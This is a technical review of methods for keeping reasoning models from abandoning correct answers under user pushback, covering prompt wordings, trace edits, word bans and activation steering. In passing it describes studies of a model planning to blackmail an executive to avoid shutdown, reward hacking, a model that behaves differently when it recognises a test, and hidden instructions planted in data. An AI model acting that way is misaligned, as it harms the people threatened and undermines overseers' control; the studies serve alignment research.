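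The persistence and reason wordings differ when the user is right. For example, a model might answer 20 when asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, a question from Bogdan and colleagues. If the user objects that the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, a model following the persistence wording stays at 20, while one following the reason wording checks the leading digit and changes to 19. Even if the user says only "I don't think that's right", a model following the reason wording should check its answer, and might find the mistake.

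Some wordings are closer to persistence than they look. For example, *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of sycophancy over several turns, includes an instruction for the model to be skeptical of information directly from the user. That instruction would also apply to the user's correct point about the leading 6.

The reason wording can fail if a model invents an error while looking for one, or repeats its mistake during the check and keeps a wrong answer. The wording also doesn't make clear what counts as new information. In an example from *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, but switched to Venus because the user said most people disagree. To cover such cases, the instruction would have to add that other people's opinions don't count unless they come with a reason.

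Lee gives a formula that shows what is at stake. If a is the accuracy before a challenge, c the share of wrong answers the model then corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Lee challenged Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the model had up to 1,024 tokens to reply, its initial accuracy (a) was 66.0%. After the challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (c) and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones (k), which raised accuracy by 5.7 points. A persistence instruction that worked perfectly would make the model keep every answer and lose that gain. Even an instruction that stopped every harmful flip would result in lower accuracy than no instruction if it also reduced the correction rate below 16.8%.

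### Tests of instructions against giving in

Lee also came closest to testing the reason wording directly, with a system prompt that told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. The share of right answers the model abandoned went from 7.9% to 7.3%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected went from 13.4% to 14.2%, so the instruction had no measurable effect.

This is weak evidence against the wording, because the model replied with thinking off and a limit of 96 tokens. Even with 256 tokens, 83% of its replies were cut off, so at 96 it had almost no room to look for a reason. The test could also have missed a moderate effect. If it used 1,000 questions, like Lee's main run, a fall of about 3.5 points in abandoned answers would be within the margin of error. I found no test of this wording with thinking on.

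The largest relevant test with reasoning on comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They asked three models 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from Chinese search queries, and allowed "uncertain" as a third answer. The user's opinion came in the same message as the question, so this measures the pull of an opinion, not pushback against an answer already given. The instruction told the model not to accommodate the user's view unless the claim was true. Accuracy with reasoning on was as follows:

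| Model | No opinion | User wrong, without → with instruction | User right, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 61.3% | 56.1% → 63.3% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.7% | 54.8% → 51.6% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 62.8% | 63.0% → 58.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

Without the instruction, Qwen-Plus scored 14.9 points higher when the user was right than when the user was wrong. With it, the gap was 1.1 points, so the model almost ignored the user's opinion. Based on these figures, the instruction improves Qwen-Plus's overall accuracy only if users are wrong more than about 48% of the time. DeepSeek and Doubao became less accurate with the instruction whether the user was right or wrong.

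Liu and colleagues also tracked individual answers when the user was wrong. Across the three models, with reasoning on and off, the instruction cut the share of initially right answers that turned wrong by up to 6.5 percentage points, but raised the share that turned "uncertain" by up to 9.4 points.

The instruction may not have caused that. The same prompt also added a definition of "uncertain" that covered low confidence, and it moved the user's opinion ahead of the question. Either change could have affected the answers. Testing the new layout and definition without the instruction would settle this.

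*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar drawback in newer models. It gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. The models then adopted fewer of the user's claims, but also fewer claims from sources described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the claims corrected a mistake the model had made.

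The two drops had a correlation of 0.87, so they tended to be large or small together, but their sizes could still differ. For example, a prompt that cut deference to users by 40 points and trust in experts by 10 would fit this pattern. The correlation is also based on few data points, from four models and two prompts.

Without any extra prompt, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims and 27% of claims from reliable sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. An instruction strong enough to help Sonnet 5 could therefore easily make Opus 5 too stubborn.

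*SWAY* (2026), a study of how a user's assumptions affect answers, found that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic had very different effects across models. In some, it left sycophancy unchanged or increased it. A longer prompt with ten worked examples had the model work out its answer under the opposite assumption, and then while ignoring the user's assumption. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, but it overcorrected Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user's assumption and now leaned further against it.

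### Restating, formatting and repeating

We found no direct tests of whether restating the conclusion, fixing the answer format or repeating the question prevents flips, but there are some related results.

**Restating the conclusion** of the trace in the visible reply, just before the answer, should make the answer agree with the trace. This helps only if the trace is right more often than the answer when they differ. When Li and colleagues regenerated answers to match the trace, the original answer seemed to be right more often. On general-knowledge questions, the method corrected a wrong answer in 13% of the cases where it intervened and made a right answer wrong in 56%, lowering accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

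Their method stepped in only when the judge found that the trace and the answer disagreed, so the right answers it broke had all followed traces that concluded something else. Many of the mismatches were of this kind, and an instruction to restate the trace's conclusion would put those right answers at risk too. The instruction may fix more answers for each one it breaks when the user doesn't push back repeatedly, as in the Gemini example, where the trace was right and only the final yes or no was wrong.

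**Fixing the format** so that the reply begins with the answer can prevent a mismatch between the trace and the answer. It leaves no visible text before the answer in which the model could shift to the user's option. A reasoning model can still reconsider in its trace, but a model without one has no chance to. When Lee forced OLMo-2 7B, which has no trace, to answer a challenge immediately, it never changed its answer. With full replies, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers but corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

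The prompt can also ask for the answer in the terms the model reasons in. Gemini worked out which village was farther south and then had to convert that into yes or no. Asking for the name of the village would remove the conversion. Yes/no questions also have a problem under pushback, which *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found shifts models towards "no". Some flips in this format may reflect that shift rather than a reassessment of the question.

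**Repeating the question** after an objection puts the problem and its options next to the new response, which may lead the model to solve the problem again instead of replying to the complaint. Li and colleagues repeated the question in every round of pushback and Qwen3-32B still flipped, so repetition alone is not enough. They did not test the model without the repetition, so it might have prevented many flips or none.

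### An instruction inside the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu et al., 2025) places an instruction at the start of the trace, written as if it were the model's own thought. If the user asks for a text without commas, the trace begins "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the model continues from there. This method requires control over the trace, which most providers of closed models don't offer.

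In one test, a model had to carry out a main task and ignore an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. R1-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ignored the hidden instruction 34.8% of the time. A reminder in the prompt raised this to 46.2%, an instruction in the trace to 50.2%, and both together to 66.4%. Quality on the main task barely changed. On a benchmark of checkable instructions, adding the trace instruction to the plain prompt raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points across four models.

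Wu and colleagues use attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to explain the advantage over ordinary prompts. While reasoning, the models drew mostly on the trace and little on the prompt. The explanation is plausible, but attention maps don't show what caused the improvement.

These tasks measure whether a model follows an instruction, not whether it keeps a correct answer. The method does not appear to have been tested on answer flips, and the results on where to place the instruction may not apply to them. On a safety benchmark, instructions worked better at the start of the trace than in the middle or near the end, perhaps because a model is hard to redirect once it has been reasoning towards an answer. A mismatch arises after the trace has reached its conclusion, so an instruction near the end might be better at preventing it.

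Longer safety instructions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. An instruction to keep an answer could similarly block good changes along with bad ones.

### Choosing a wording

Trying many wordings on the same questions will make one look effective even if none of them works. Suppose ten instructions with no effect are each tested on 200 questions that the model first answers correctly, and the true flip rate is 12%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten rates will average about 8.5%. Researchers should therefore choose the wording on one set of questions and test it once on another.

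The test set has to be fairly large. Detecting a fall from 12% to 8% with 80% power takes about 880 initially right answers per condition, or fewer if the analysis pairs the results by question.

The objections also need to be split between tuning and testing. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* compared objections that assert the opposite answer with ones that only challenge the model, and found that the rankings of eleven models on the two kinds were almost unrelated. A prompt tuned on "Are you sure?" may therefore do nothing against "The answer is B". Shapira and colleagues used a suitable split to test a different intervention, removing some of the model's weights. They chose which weights to remove using one group of user statements, then tested the result on paraphrases, more natural wordings and different tactics, such as saying how much the user wants a certain answer.

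Any added instruction can change a model's answers, so a fair test compares an anti-flip prompt with an irrelevant instruction of the same token length in the same place. This control could be a few sentences on units and spelling, and it should not mention checking, confidence or the user. We found no test of an anti-flip prompt that used such a control.

Answers can also change without an objection. To account for this, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* compares each flip rate with a matched run in which the user's line is deleted. Combining the two controls gives four flip rates, F, for the tested instruction T and the irrelevant instruction I. The effect of the wording on flips caused by the objection is then

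E = [F(T, objection) − F(T, no objection)] − [F(I, objection) − F(I, no objection)]

A negative E means that the tested wording reduces these flips. E should be calculated separately for harmful flips and useful corrections, since an instruction to persist will tend to reduce both. Some objections should contain real evidence, as in the tests in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026). When a model abandons an answer spontaneously, there is no objection to delete, so the comparison is between the tested instruction and an irrelevant one, with flips counted from answers forced at points along the trace.

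## Editing the text of the reasoning trace

An instruction in the prompt affects the whole response, including reasoning that was going well. Someone editing the trace can instead wait until the model starts to drop its answer, then change only the sentence that raises the doubt. But the model keeps writing after the edit, and can contradict an inserted sentence or restate a deleted one in other words.

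### Five edits to one trace

In most of these edits, a program stops the generation at the end of a sentence, changes the text and returns it to the model as the start of its trace. The model then continues from the changed text. A handwritten sentence has the same effect as an identical one that the model generated in the same place.

The following trace is invented. The question is again how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and the right answer is 19.

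1. "In decimal, this number is 419,430."
2. "That is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits."
3. "Wait, each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits."
4. "There are five of them, so the answer should be 20."

Sentence 4 overlooks the shorter leading digit and drops the correct result. The table shows how each edit could intervene before sentence 4.

| Edit | What the program does | What the model continues from |
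|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Stops after sentence 3 and adds a sentence | 1, 2, 3, "Before changing my answer, I should find the error in the first calculation." |
| Replacement | Stops after sentence 3 and swaps it for another | 1, 2, "So the answer is 19." |
| Deletion | Stops after sentence 3 and removes it | 1, 2 |
| Word suppression | Prevents the model from choosing "Wait" | 1, 2 and a different next word |
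| Resampling | Returns to the end of sentence 2, generates several next sentences and keeps one that doesn't question the result | 1, 2, "The question asks for the number of digits, which is 19." |

The replacement is the most forceful of these edits and also the riskiest, since it would hold the model to a wrong answer just as firmly as to a right one. The insertion leaves the model free to change its answer if it finds a real error.

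Deleting the last sentence is the same as resampling it once and accepting the result. But deleting a sentence from the middle can leave the error in the text. If the program removes sentence 3 but keeps sentence 4, for example, the wrong total remains and the model can continue from it.

Word suppression changes the probabilities instead of the text. For a set B of banned tokens, every other token y gets the probability

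P′(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(B))

Suppose the model would start sentence 3 with "Wait" 60% of the time, "But" 20%, "So" 15% and something else 5%. Banning "Wait" raises "But" to 50% and "So" to 37.5%. The same objection can therefore still appear half the time, starting with "But".

### Why deleted content comes back

Deleting a doubt from the trace returns the model to the same context in which it first wrote that doubt, so it may write it again. If it does so in 80% of continuations, getting one without the doubt takes five attempts on average. The doubt can also return several sentences later, so checking only the next sentence isn't enough.

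Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently a sentence's content returns after the sentence is removed, and call this resilience. They cut the trace just before the target sentence, regenerate the rest and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they cut again just before that sentence and repeat. They stop when a continuation contains no close match or when they reach a fixed limit. The score is the number of continuations in which the content came back.

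In the example, the first continuation might say "But a base-16 digit is four bits" and the second might repeat the point later. If the third never mentions it, the score is 2, although removing the content took three resamplings. The paper's main text describes resilience as the number of interventions needed, which would be 3, so scores are comparable only if they were counted the same way. The score also depends on the similarity threshold and the length of the continuation, because longer text has more chances to contain a match.

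Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sentences about the model's survival were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Planning sentences, such as one proposing to threaten the executive with exposure, were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

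Part of that effect comes from how they measure it. They compare the original with responses in which the content never reappears, and a response that never mentions a threat is unlikely to end in one. The same problem would arise with answer flips. Removing every sentence that says "the answer is 20" will almost certainly change the answer, but it won't show why the model arrived at 20. Removing the reason, that each digit stands for four bits, would be more informative.

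When a user's suggestion causes the flip, there may be no single sentence in the trace whose removal would prevent it. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each problem, they took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and added progressively longer parts of it to a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

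### How models respond to edited traces

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models undo edits. They took traces from nine open-weight models on 600 competition math problems that every model had solved. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact or replacing a step with text from Wikipedia. They then had the same model continue from the edit eight times.

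In most conditions, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. They often wrote an objection to the new text immediately. After a false statement about multiplying by 9, a distilled 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct sentence from another model, before concluding that the sentence was right. Adding a true sentence to protect an answer can therefore trigger a recheck.

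This seems to conflict with *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, where a planted error changed most answers. But that experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and forced an answer immediately after the edit, while von Recum and colleagues let the models keep reasoning. An edit can therefore have a strong immediate effect that later disappears. Von Recum and colleagues also used problems that all the models could solve, which makes recovery easier. An inserted sentence might have a more lasting effect on a question where the model is unsure.

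Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the trace. After an edit 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems, even when a weaker model had written the beginning. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on only 65% to 68%, regardless of which model had written the beginning.

Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, keeping its content but changing its style. They had classed this edit as harmless, but it was the most damaging one and lowered accuracy most consistently. Expressions of doubt fell from 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces to 7.6% of the sentences that followed the paraphrase. Paraphrasing early in the trace shortened the reasoning by about 60% in four of five models.

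This result is a reason for caution about trying to prevent flips by making a trace sound more confident. Paraphrasing changes many other features of the text, though, so the missing doubt may not have caused the errors. The experiment also started only from correct answers, so it couldn't measure how often an edit corrects a wrong one.

On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an edit raised the recovery rate by 6.6 to 20.5 percentage points when the edit had introduced an unrelated topic. When the edit had introduced a wrong reasoning step, the gain was always below one percentage point. Prompting a model to doubt itself seems to help it return to the question, but does little to help it find a plausible error.

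### Suppressing "Wait" and similar words

Researchers have mostly studied word suppression as a way to shorten traces. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) bans a list of words throughout the response. To build the list, the researchers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 problems and picked the 15 most frequent words of this kind, starting from "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". They describe the method as more efficient with acceptable performance.

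Stable accuracy doesn't show whether the ban prevents harmful flips, though. Accuracy stays the same if the ban blocks ten harmful flips and ten useful corrections, or if it blocks neither because the model reconsiders using words that aren't banned.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more selective method, which suppresses "Wait" only when the model gives it a low probability. In the paper's experiments, a low-probability "Wait" tended to introduce a reflection that merely confirmed what the model had already written. Suppressing "Wait" at probabilities up to about 0.3 shortened the output and maintained performance. Other words could still introduce the reflections that the model needed.

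Filtering out reflections that confirm the current answer is useful for saving tokens, but it is probably the wrong way to prevent flips, because it leaves in most of the reflections that change the answer.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how well "wait" separates errors from correct steps in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They gave models the beginning of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. In OLMo-3 7B after reinforcement learning, it followed 73.7% of the versions with an error and 25.4% of the correct ones.

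At these rates, if 5% of the places where the model might write "wait" follow an error, only about 13% of the "waits" it writes follow one. The other 87% are false alarms that follow correct work. A complete ban would remove these false alarms, but it would also remove the word after nearly three quarters of the errors. The figures apply only to arithmetic errors that the researchers planted, and they don't measure how many false alarms would have led to a harmful flip.

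Models also differ a lot in how often they write "wait". OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes it only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, though it starts sentences with "but" 98.3 times and "perhaps" 28.1 times. A list made for QwQ-32B might therefore miss most of this model's hesitation. Adding "but" to the list would also block many ordinary sentences. Even within one model, reinforcement learning changed the common form from "Wait," to versions without the comma, so a ban needs to cover spelling variants.

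Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the models still almost never wrote it. So a model can reason well without the word, but this is weaker evidence that banning it is safe in a model that has learned to use it.

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It uses a prompt to ask the model to avoid reflection markers, separately bans the tokens, and checks whether reflection continues in other forms. Its very broad list of markers includes "I", "we", "Let" and "Using". If banning all of these lowers accuracy, the cause could be the loss of ordinary mathematical phrasing as much as the loss of reflection.

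Suppression looks particularly unpromising when a user has suggested a wrong answer. In the hint experiment by Macar and colleagues, "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint. More rechecking was needed in these cases, and banning the word would have reduced it further.

### Inserted or resampled text

Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences with resampled ones in the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. They tried to make the model reconsider with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed an alternative. The inserted sentences were off-policy edits, text the model would probably not have written at that point. They were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other traces. For on-policy resampling, the researchers generated candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended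 meaning.

Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior.

A later forum post reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared inserting fixed text at random points in the trace, substituting fixed text for certain phrases, and resampling whenever one of those phrases appeared. Random insertion reduced blackmail the most, while substitution was best at reducing reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Resampling was ineffective against both behaviors, even with more interventions per trace.

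| | Macar and colleagues | Forum comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for blackmail | Four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Purpose of resampling | Find a sentence with a wanted meaning | Avoid an unwanted word |
| Position | Five influential sentences per trace, with random positions as a check | Random for insertion, at certain phrases for the other methods |
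| Amount of inserted text | One sentence at a time | Repeated, about every tenth of the trace |
| Outcome | Change in the rate of the behavior | Share of responses with the wanted behavior |

The two experiments used "resampling" to mean different things, which explains their different results much better than the models or outcomes do. Both used a version of DeepSeek-R1 and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail. In the forum comparison, a program regenerated the text up to ten times to remove words such as "leverage" and "pressure". The model could still write the same plan without those words. This result fits the finding on resilience, that planning content tends to come back. It provides little evidence about resampling that selects a sentence expressing doubt about the plan.

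The results for inserted text are harder to reconcile, possibly because the amount of inserted text differed. A model can easily pass over a single "But is that ethical?", but with a reminder at every tenth of the trace, there is always one close to the decision. Random insertion may also have done better than the other methods simply because it made more edits. It used its full allowance in most responses, while the other methods made an edit only when a listed phrase appeared.

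The wording of the inserted text could matter too. Many of the sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and only raised a question. The forum comparison also used text that stated a conclusion. In one setting, a model had been trained to write code differently when it recognized a test. When it began to object with "Wait, but", the phrase was replaced with a statement that this was real use. In the example given, this edit alone stopped the objection.

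Macar and colleagues' figures only partly support their explanation that off-policy text is weak because it fits the trace poorly. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had happened after 24% to 28% of off-policy sentences, compared with 11% of resampled ones. But it changed its plan almost as often after off-policy sentences (62% to 65%) as after resampled ones (67%). The off-policy sentences changed the reasoning, but not reliably in the intended direction. For example, after "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one trace moved from a technical problem to exploiting the executive's affair.

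Resampled sentences also tend to be more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, which a generic handwritten sentence can't do. Using the model's token probabilities to help choose inserted sentences didn't close the gap with resampled ones. This suggests that a sentence needs to be relevant to the argument as well as likely.

Neither experiment measured answer flips. The closest test is a smaller one by Macar and colleagues on math problems, which found no clear advantage for resampling. Resampled sentences had no local effect 32% of the time, compared with 9% for handwritten ones, and they changed the plan less often (55% against 65%). However, their average effect was slightly higher, at 3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that corrections in math depend less on context.

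The blackmail experiments also tried to create doubt, whereas preventing a flip usually means stopping doubt. The evidence doesn't yet favor either handwritten or resampled sentences for preventing flips. Settling the question would require comparing the two kinds of sentence, with the same meaning, at the same points and in equal numbers, on problems where the model sometimes abandons a right answer.

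### Making the answer follow the trace

When the trace is right and only the final answer is wrong, the obvious repair is to keep the trace and rewrite the answer. Li and colleagues tried this by regenerating answers that disagreed with the trace, and the table gives their full results.

| Dataset | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy | Change in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
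| General knowledge | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points | +11.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points | +9.3 points |
| GSM8K | not reported | 0% | +0.1 points | −0.9 points |

The two middle columns are shares of the cases where the repair intervened. On both multiple-choice datasets, the repair caused more of the flips it was meant to prevent.

Li and colleagues blame the regeneration step. They argue that because the pressured trace also contains the user's option, an answer written to match the trace picks that option about as often as the right one. This could explain why the method corrected so few answers. It explains the broken answers less well, because the judge had read a wrong option from those traces, so even a new answer that followed them perfectly would have been wrong.

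Copying the judged letter directly would therefore not avoid the harm. On general knowledge, it would turn right answers wrong in at least the same 56% of cases and could correct at most the other 44%, a net loss of at least 12 right answers per 100 interventions. On MMLU-Pro, it would turn right answers wrong in at least 35% of cases and could correct at most 65%, so the net effect could be a gain or a loss.

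These limits hold only if every "broken" answer was right just before the repair. Li and colleagues compared paired runs with and without the repair, and a repaired answer stays in the conversation and can affect later rounds. If they counted an answer as broken when it was wrong in the run with the repair but right in the other run, some of the broken answers may already have been wrong before the repair.

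Errors by the judge could also produce this pattern. Li and colleagues rule them out based on their check with GPT-4o, but that check included no cases where the trace was wrong and the answer right, which are the ones where the repair turns a right answer into a wrong one. The letter probabilities just after the trace are better evidence that the judge read most of these traces correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that a repair should act on the token probabilities while the model writes its answer, but they didn't test one. A simpler option is to replace the printed answer with the trace's letter only when that letter matches the answer the model gave before the user objected. If that first answer was right, any change the rule makes corrects a wrong answer. If it was wrong, the rule can never help and will sometimes undo a useful correction. Whether the rule raises accuracy depends on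 how often each case occurs, which researchers could count in the stored conversations without generating new text.

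## Steering the model's activations

Activation steering can make a reasoning model recheck its answers much less often, but that doesn't show that it prevents harmful flips. In the most relevant experiment, which was small, steering blocked more useful corrections than harmful flips.

### Building a direction from two averages

Most steering directions come from a difference in means:

1. Collect two sets of examples that differ in one property, such as answers the model is confident about and answers it doubts.
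2. Record the activations at the same layer and the same kind of token position in every example.
3. Average the activations within each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. Try the result at several layers and strengths on validation examples, then test the best combination on new ones.

For sets M⁺ and M⁻, with h(p) for the activations in example p, the direction is

v = (1/|M⁺|) Σ h(p) − (1/|M⁻|) Σ h(q)

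where p runs over M⁺ and q over M⁻.

Suppose activations contained only two numbers. Three confident answers give (4, 7), (5, 5) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Three doubtful ones give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction v = (3, 4).

Now the model reaches a new answer with activations h = (3, 2). Steering with α = 0.5 gives

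h′ = (3, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (4.5, 4)

Suppose the later layers compute the log odds that the next word is "Wait" as 4 − h₁ − h₂/2. Steering lowers the log odds from 0 to −2.5, which reduces the probability of "Wait" from 50% to about 8%.

Suppose also that the model's stated confidence depends only on h₁. Steering along v then raises stated confidence and suppresses "Wait". Moving the same distance along (0, 1) instead would give (3, 4.5) and cut the probability of "Wait" to 22%, without changing stated confidence. So two directions can affect backtracking similarly but differ greatly in how they affect other behavior.

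The subtraction also picks up every other systematic difference between the two sets. If the confident answers mostly come late in their traces, v partly encodes position, and steering with it may make the model act as if it were near the end of its trace.

### A confidence direction and a commitment direction

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) built two directions for each of three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. They sampled about 3,000 traces per model on three math and two multiple-choice benchmarks. A judge model then marked the answer proposals, which are sentences that state a candidate answer and where the reasoning model could plausibly stop.

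To compute the confidence direction, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" to each proposal and calculated the expected digit from the model's probabilities. They split the proposals at the median expected digit and subtracted the average activations of 100 low-confidence proposals from those of 100 high-confidence ones.

The commitment direction is the average activation at final proposals, after which the model stopped reasoning, minus the average at earlier proposals, after which it continued. The next word was "Wait", "But" or a similar backtracking word after 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals, depending on the model, and after fewer than 2% of the final ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure backtracking by the probability of such a word.

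They tried two sites in each layer on 50 validation proposals, with strengths (α) from 0.25 to 1 in both directions, but did not choose from the first or last 15% of layers. α is measured in units of the average activation length at the site, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector, which is a very large change.

The next table gives the distance between the effects of positive and negative steering on 500 test proposals.

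| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 55.6 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 64.5 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | 64.1 points | 1.2 |
| Distilled R1 | Confidence | 74.4 points | 6.1 |
| Distilled R1 | Commitment | 81.4 points | 0.6 |

Steering along the confidence direction changes both confidence and backtracking. Steering along the commitment direction changes backtracking about as much but has little effect on confidence. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

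In the third of proposals where Qwen3 was least confident, the commitment direction still raised confidence by 1.2 points, about half as much as the confidence direction did. Cheng and colleagues picked the best dataset and site separately for each column, so the two figures in a table row can come from different vectors.

To test whether position explained the result, they built a second confidence direction from proposals matched on their place in the trace. Matching removed 83% of the difference in position between the two sets, but the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking, so position explains little of the result.

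The bigger problem for preventing harmful flips is that the direction represents stated confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Stated confidence had a modest correlation (0.21) with whether the model stopped at a proposal in traces that ended in a right answer, and almost no correlation (0.01) in traces that ended in a wrong one. Pushing a model toward confidence makes it more likely to settle on whatever it has just proposed.

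### Steering from a proposal onward

Changing the next word doesn't guarantee that the model will stop reasoning, so Cheng and colleagues also let it continue from each proposal and steered every token it generated. The table shows the steering strength they judged best for each model.

| Model | α | Further proposals | Remaining tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.75 | −6.21 | −1,906 | −0.6 points |
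| Qwen3 | 0.25 | −1.98 | −618 | −0.6 points |
| Distilled R1 | 0.5 | −4.36 | −1,446 | 0.0 points |
| Average | | −4.18 | −1,323 | −0.4 points |

Steering the other way added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens on average.

One of their examples is an AIME problem whose answer is 107. Without steering, Olmo proposed 107 and then wrote "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller." When they regenerated the sentence that proposed 107 with α = 0.5, Olmo proposed 107 again, wrote that it would go with that answer and ended its reasoning. This is what a successful intervention would look like, although the unsteered model might well have returned to 107 on its own.

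The accuracy column makes the method look better than it should, for two reasons. First, it covers all 500 proposals, while the proposal and token columns cover only mid-trace ones. About half of the 500 are final proposals, which left almost nothing to change afterward. If the whole loss came from the mid-trace half, the loss on that half would be about 1.2 points for Olmo and Qwen3. Second, Cheng and colleagues seem to have chosen each α using these same test results, requiring accuracy to stay close to its original level, so the loss might be larger on a new test set.

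The safe range for α is also narrow. Doubling Qwen3's α to 0.5 lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. Raising it to 0.75 lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and made the traces longer instead of shorter. Steering Olmo along the commitment direction at 0.75 cut its accuracy by 68 points and added about 20,000 tokens per trace, because the text degenerated and ran on toward the length limit.

### Steering from the first token

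In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where in the trace the proposals will appear. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried weak steering (α = 0.1) from the start of the trace, and a version that began only after 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Steering | Trace length | Average accuracy | AIME 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | None | | | 80.8% |
| | From the start | −15.2% | −2.3 points | 75.8% |
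| | After 5,000 tokens | −7.1% | −0.7 points | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 | None | | | 71.7% |
| | From the start | −8.4% | −0.4 points | 70.0% |
| | After 5,000 tokens | −3.0% | +0.4 points | 70.8% |
| Distilled R1 | None | | | 63.3% |
| | From the start | −20.0% | −1.2 points | 60.8% |
| | After 5,000 tokens | −10.4% | −0.7 points | 58.3% |

They suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped, and that delaying the steering recovers most of the loss. The averages fit this explanation, but the distilled model's AIME score fell more with the delay (5.0 points) than with steering from the start (2.5 points).

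Neither AIME result is conclusive, because both 95% intervals include zero. The benchmark has 30 problems with four traces each, so Olmo's fall from 80.8% to 75.8% is a difference of six traces out of 120. The interval for the change is −13.3 to +2.5 points for Olmo and −13.3 to +3.3 points for the distilled model with the delay.

The averages over five benchmarks are more precise. For steering from the start, the intervals are −4.3 to −0.5 points for Olmo, −2.2 to +1.5 for Qwen3 and −2.9 to +0.4 for the distilled model, so only Olmo's average loss is clearly different from zero. The only clear loss on a single benchmark was the distilled model's on OMEGA-500, a math benchmark (−7.8 to −2.1). When steering is delayed, the intervals for all three averages include zero.

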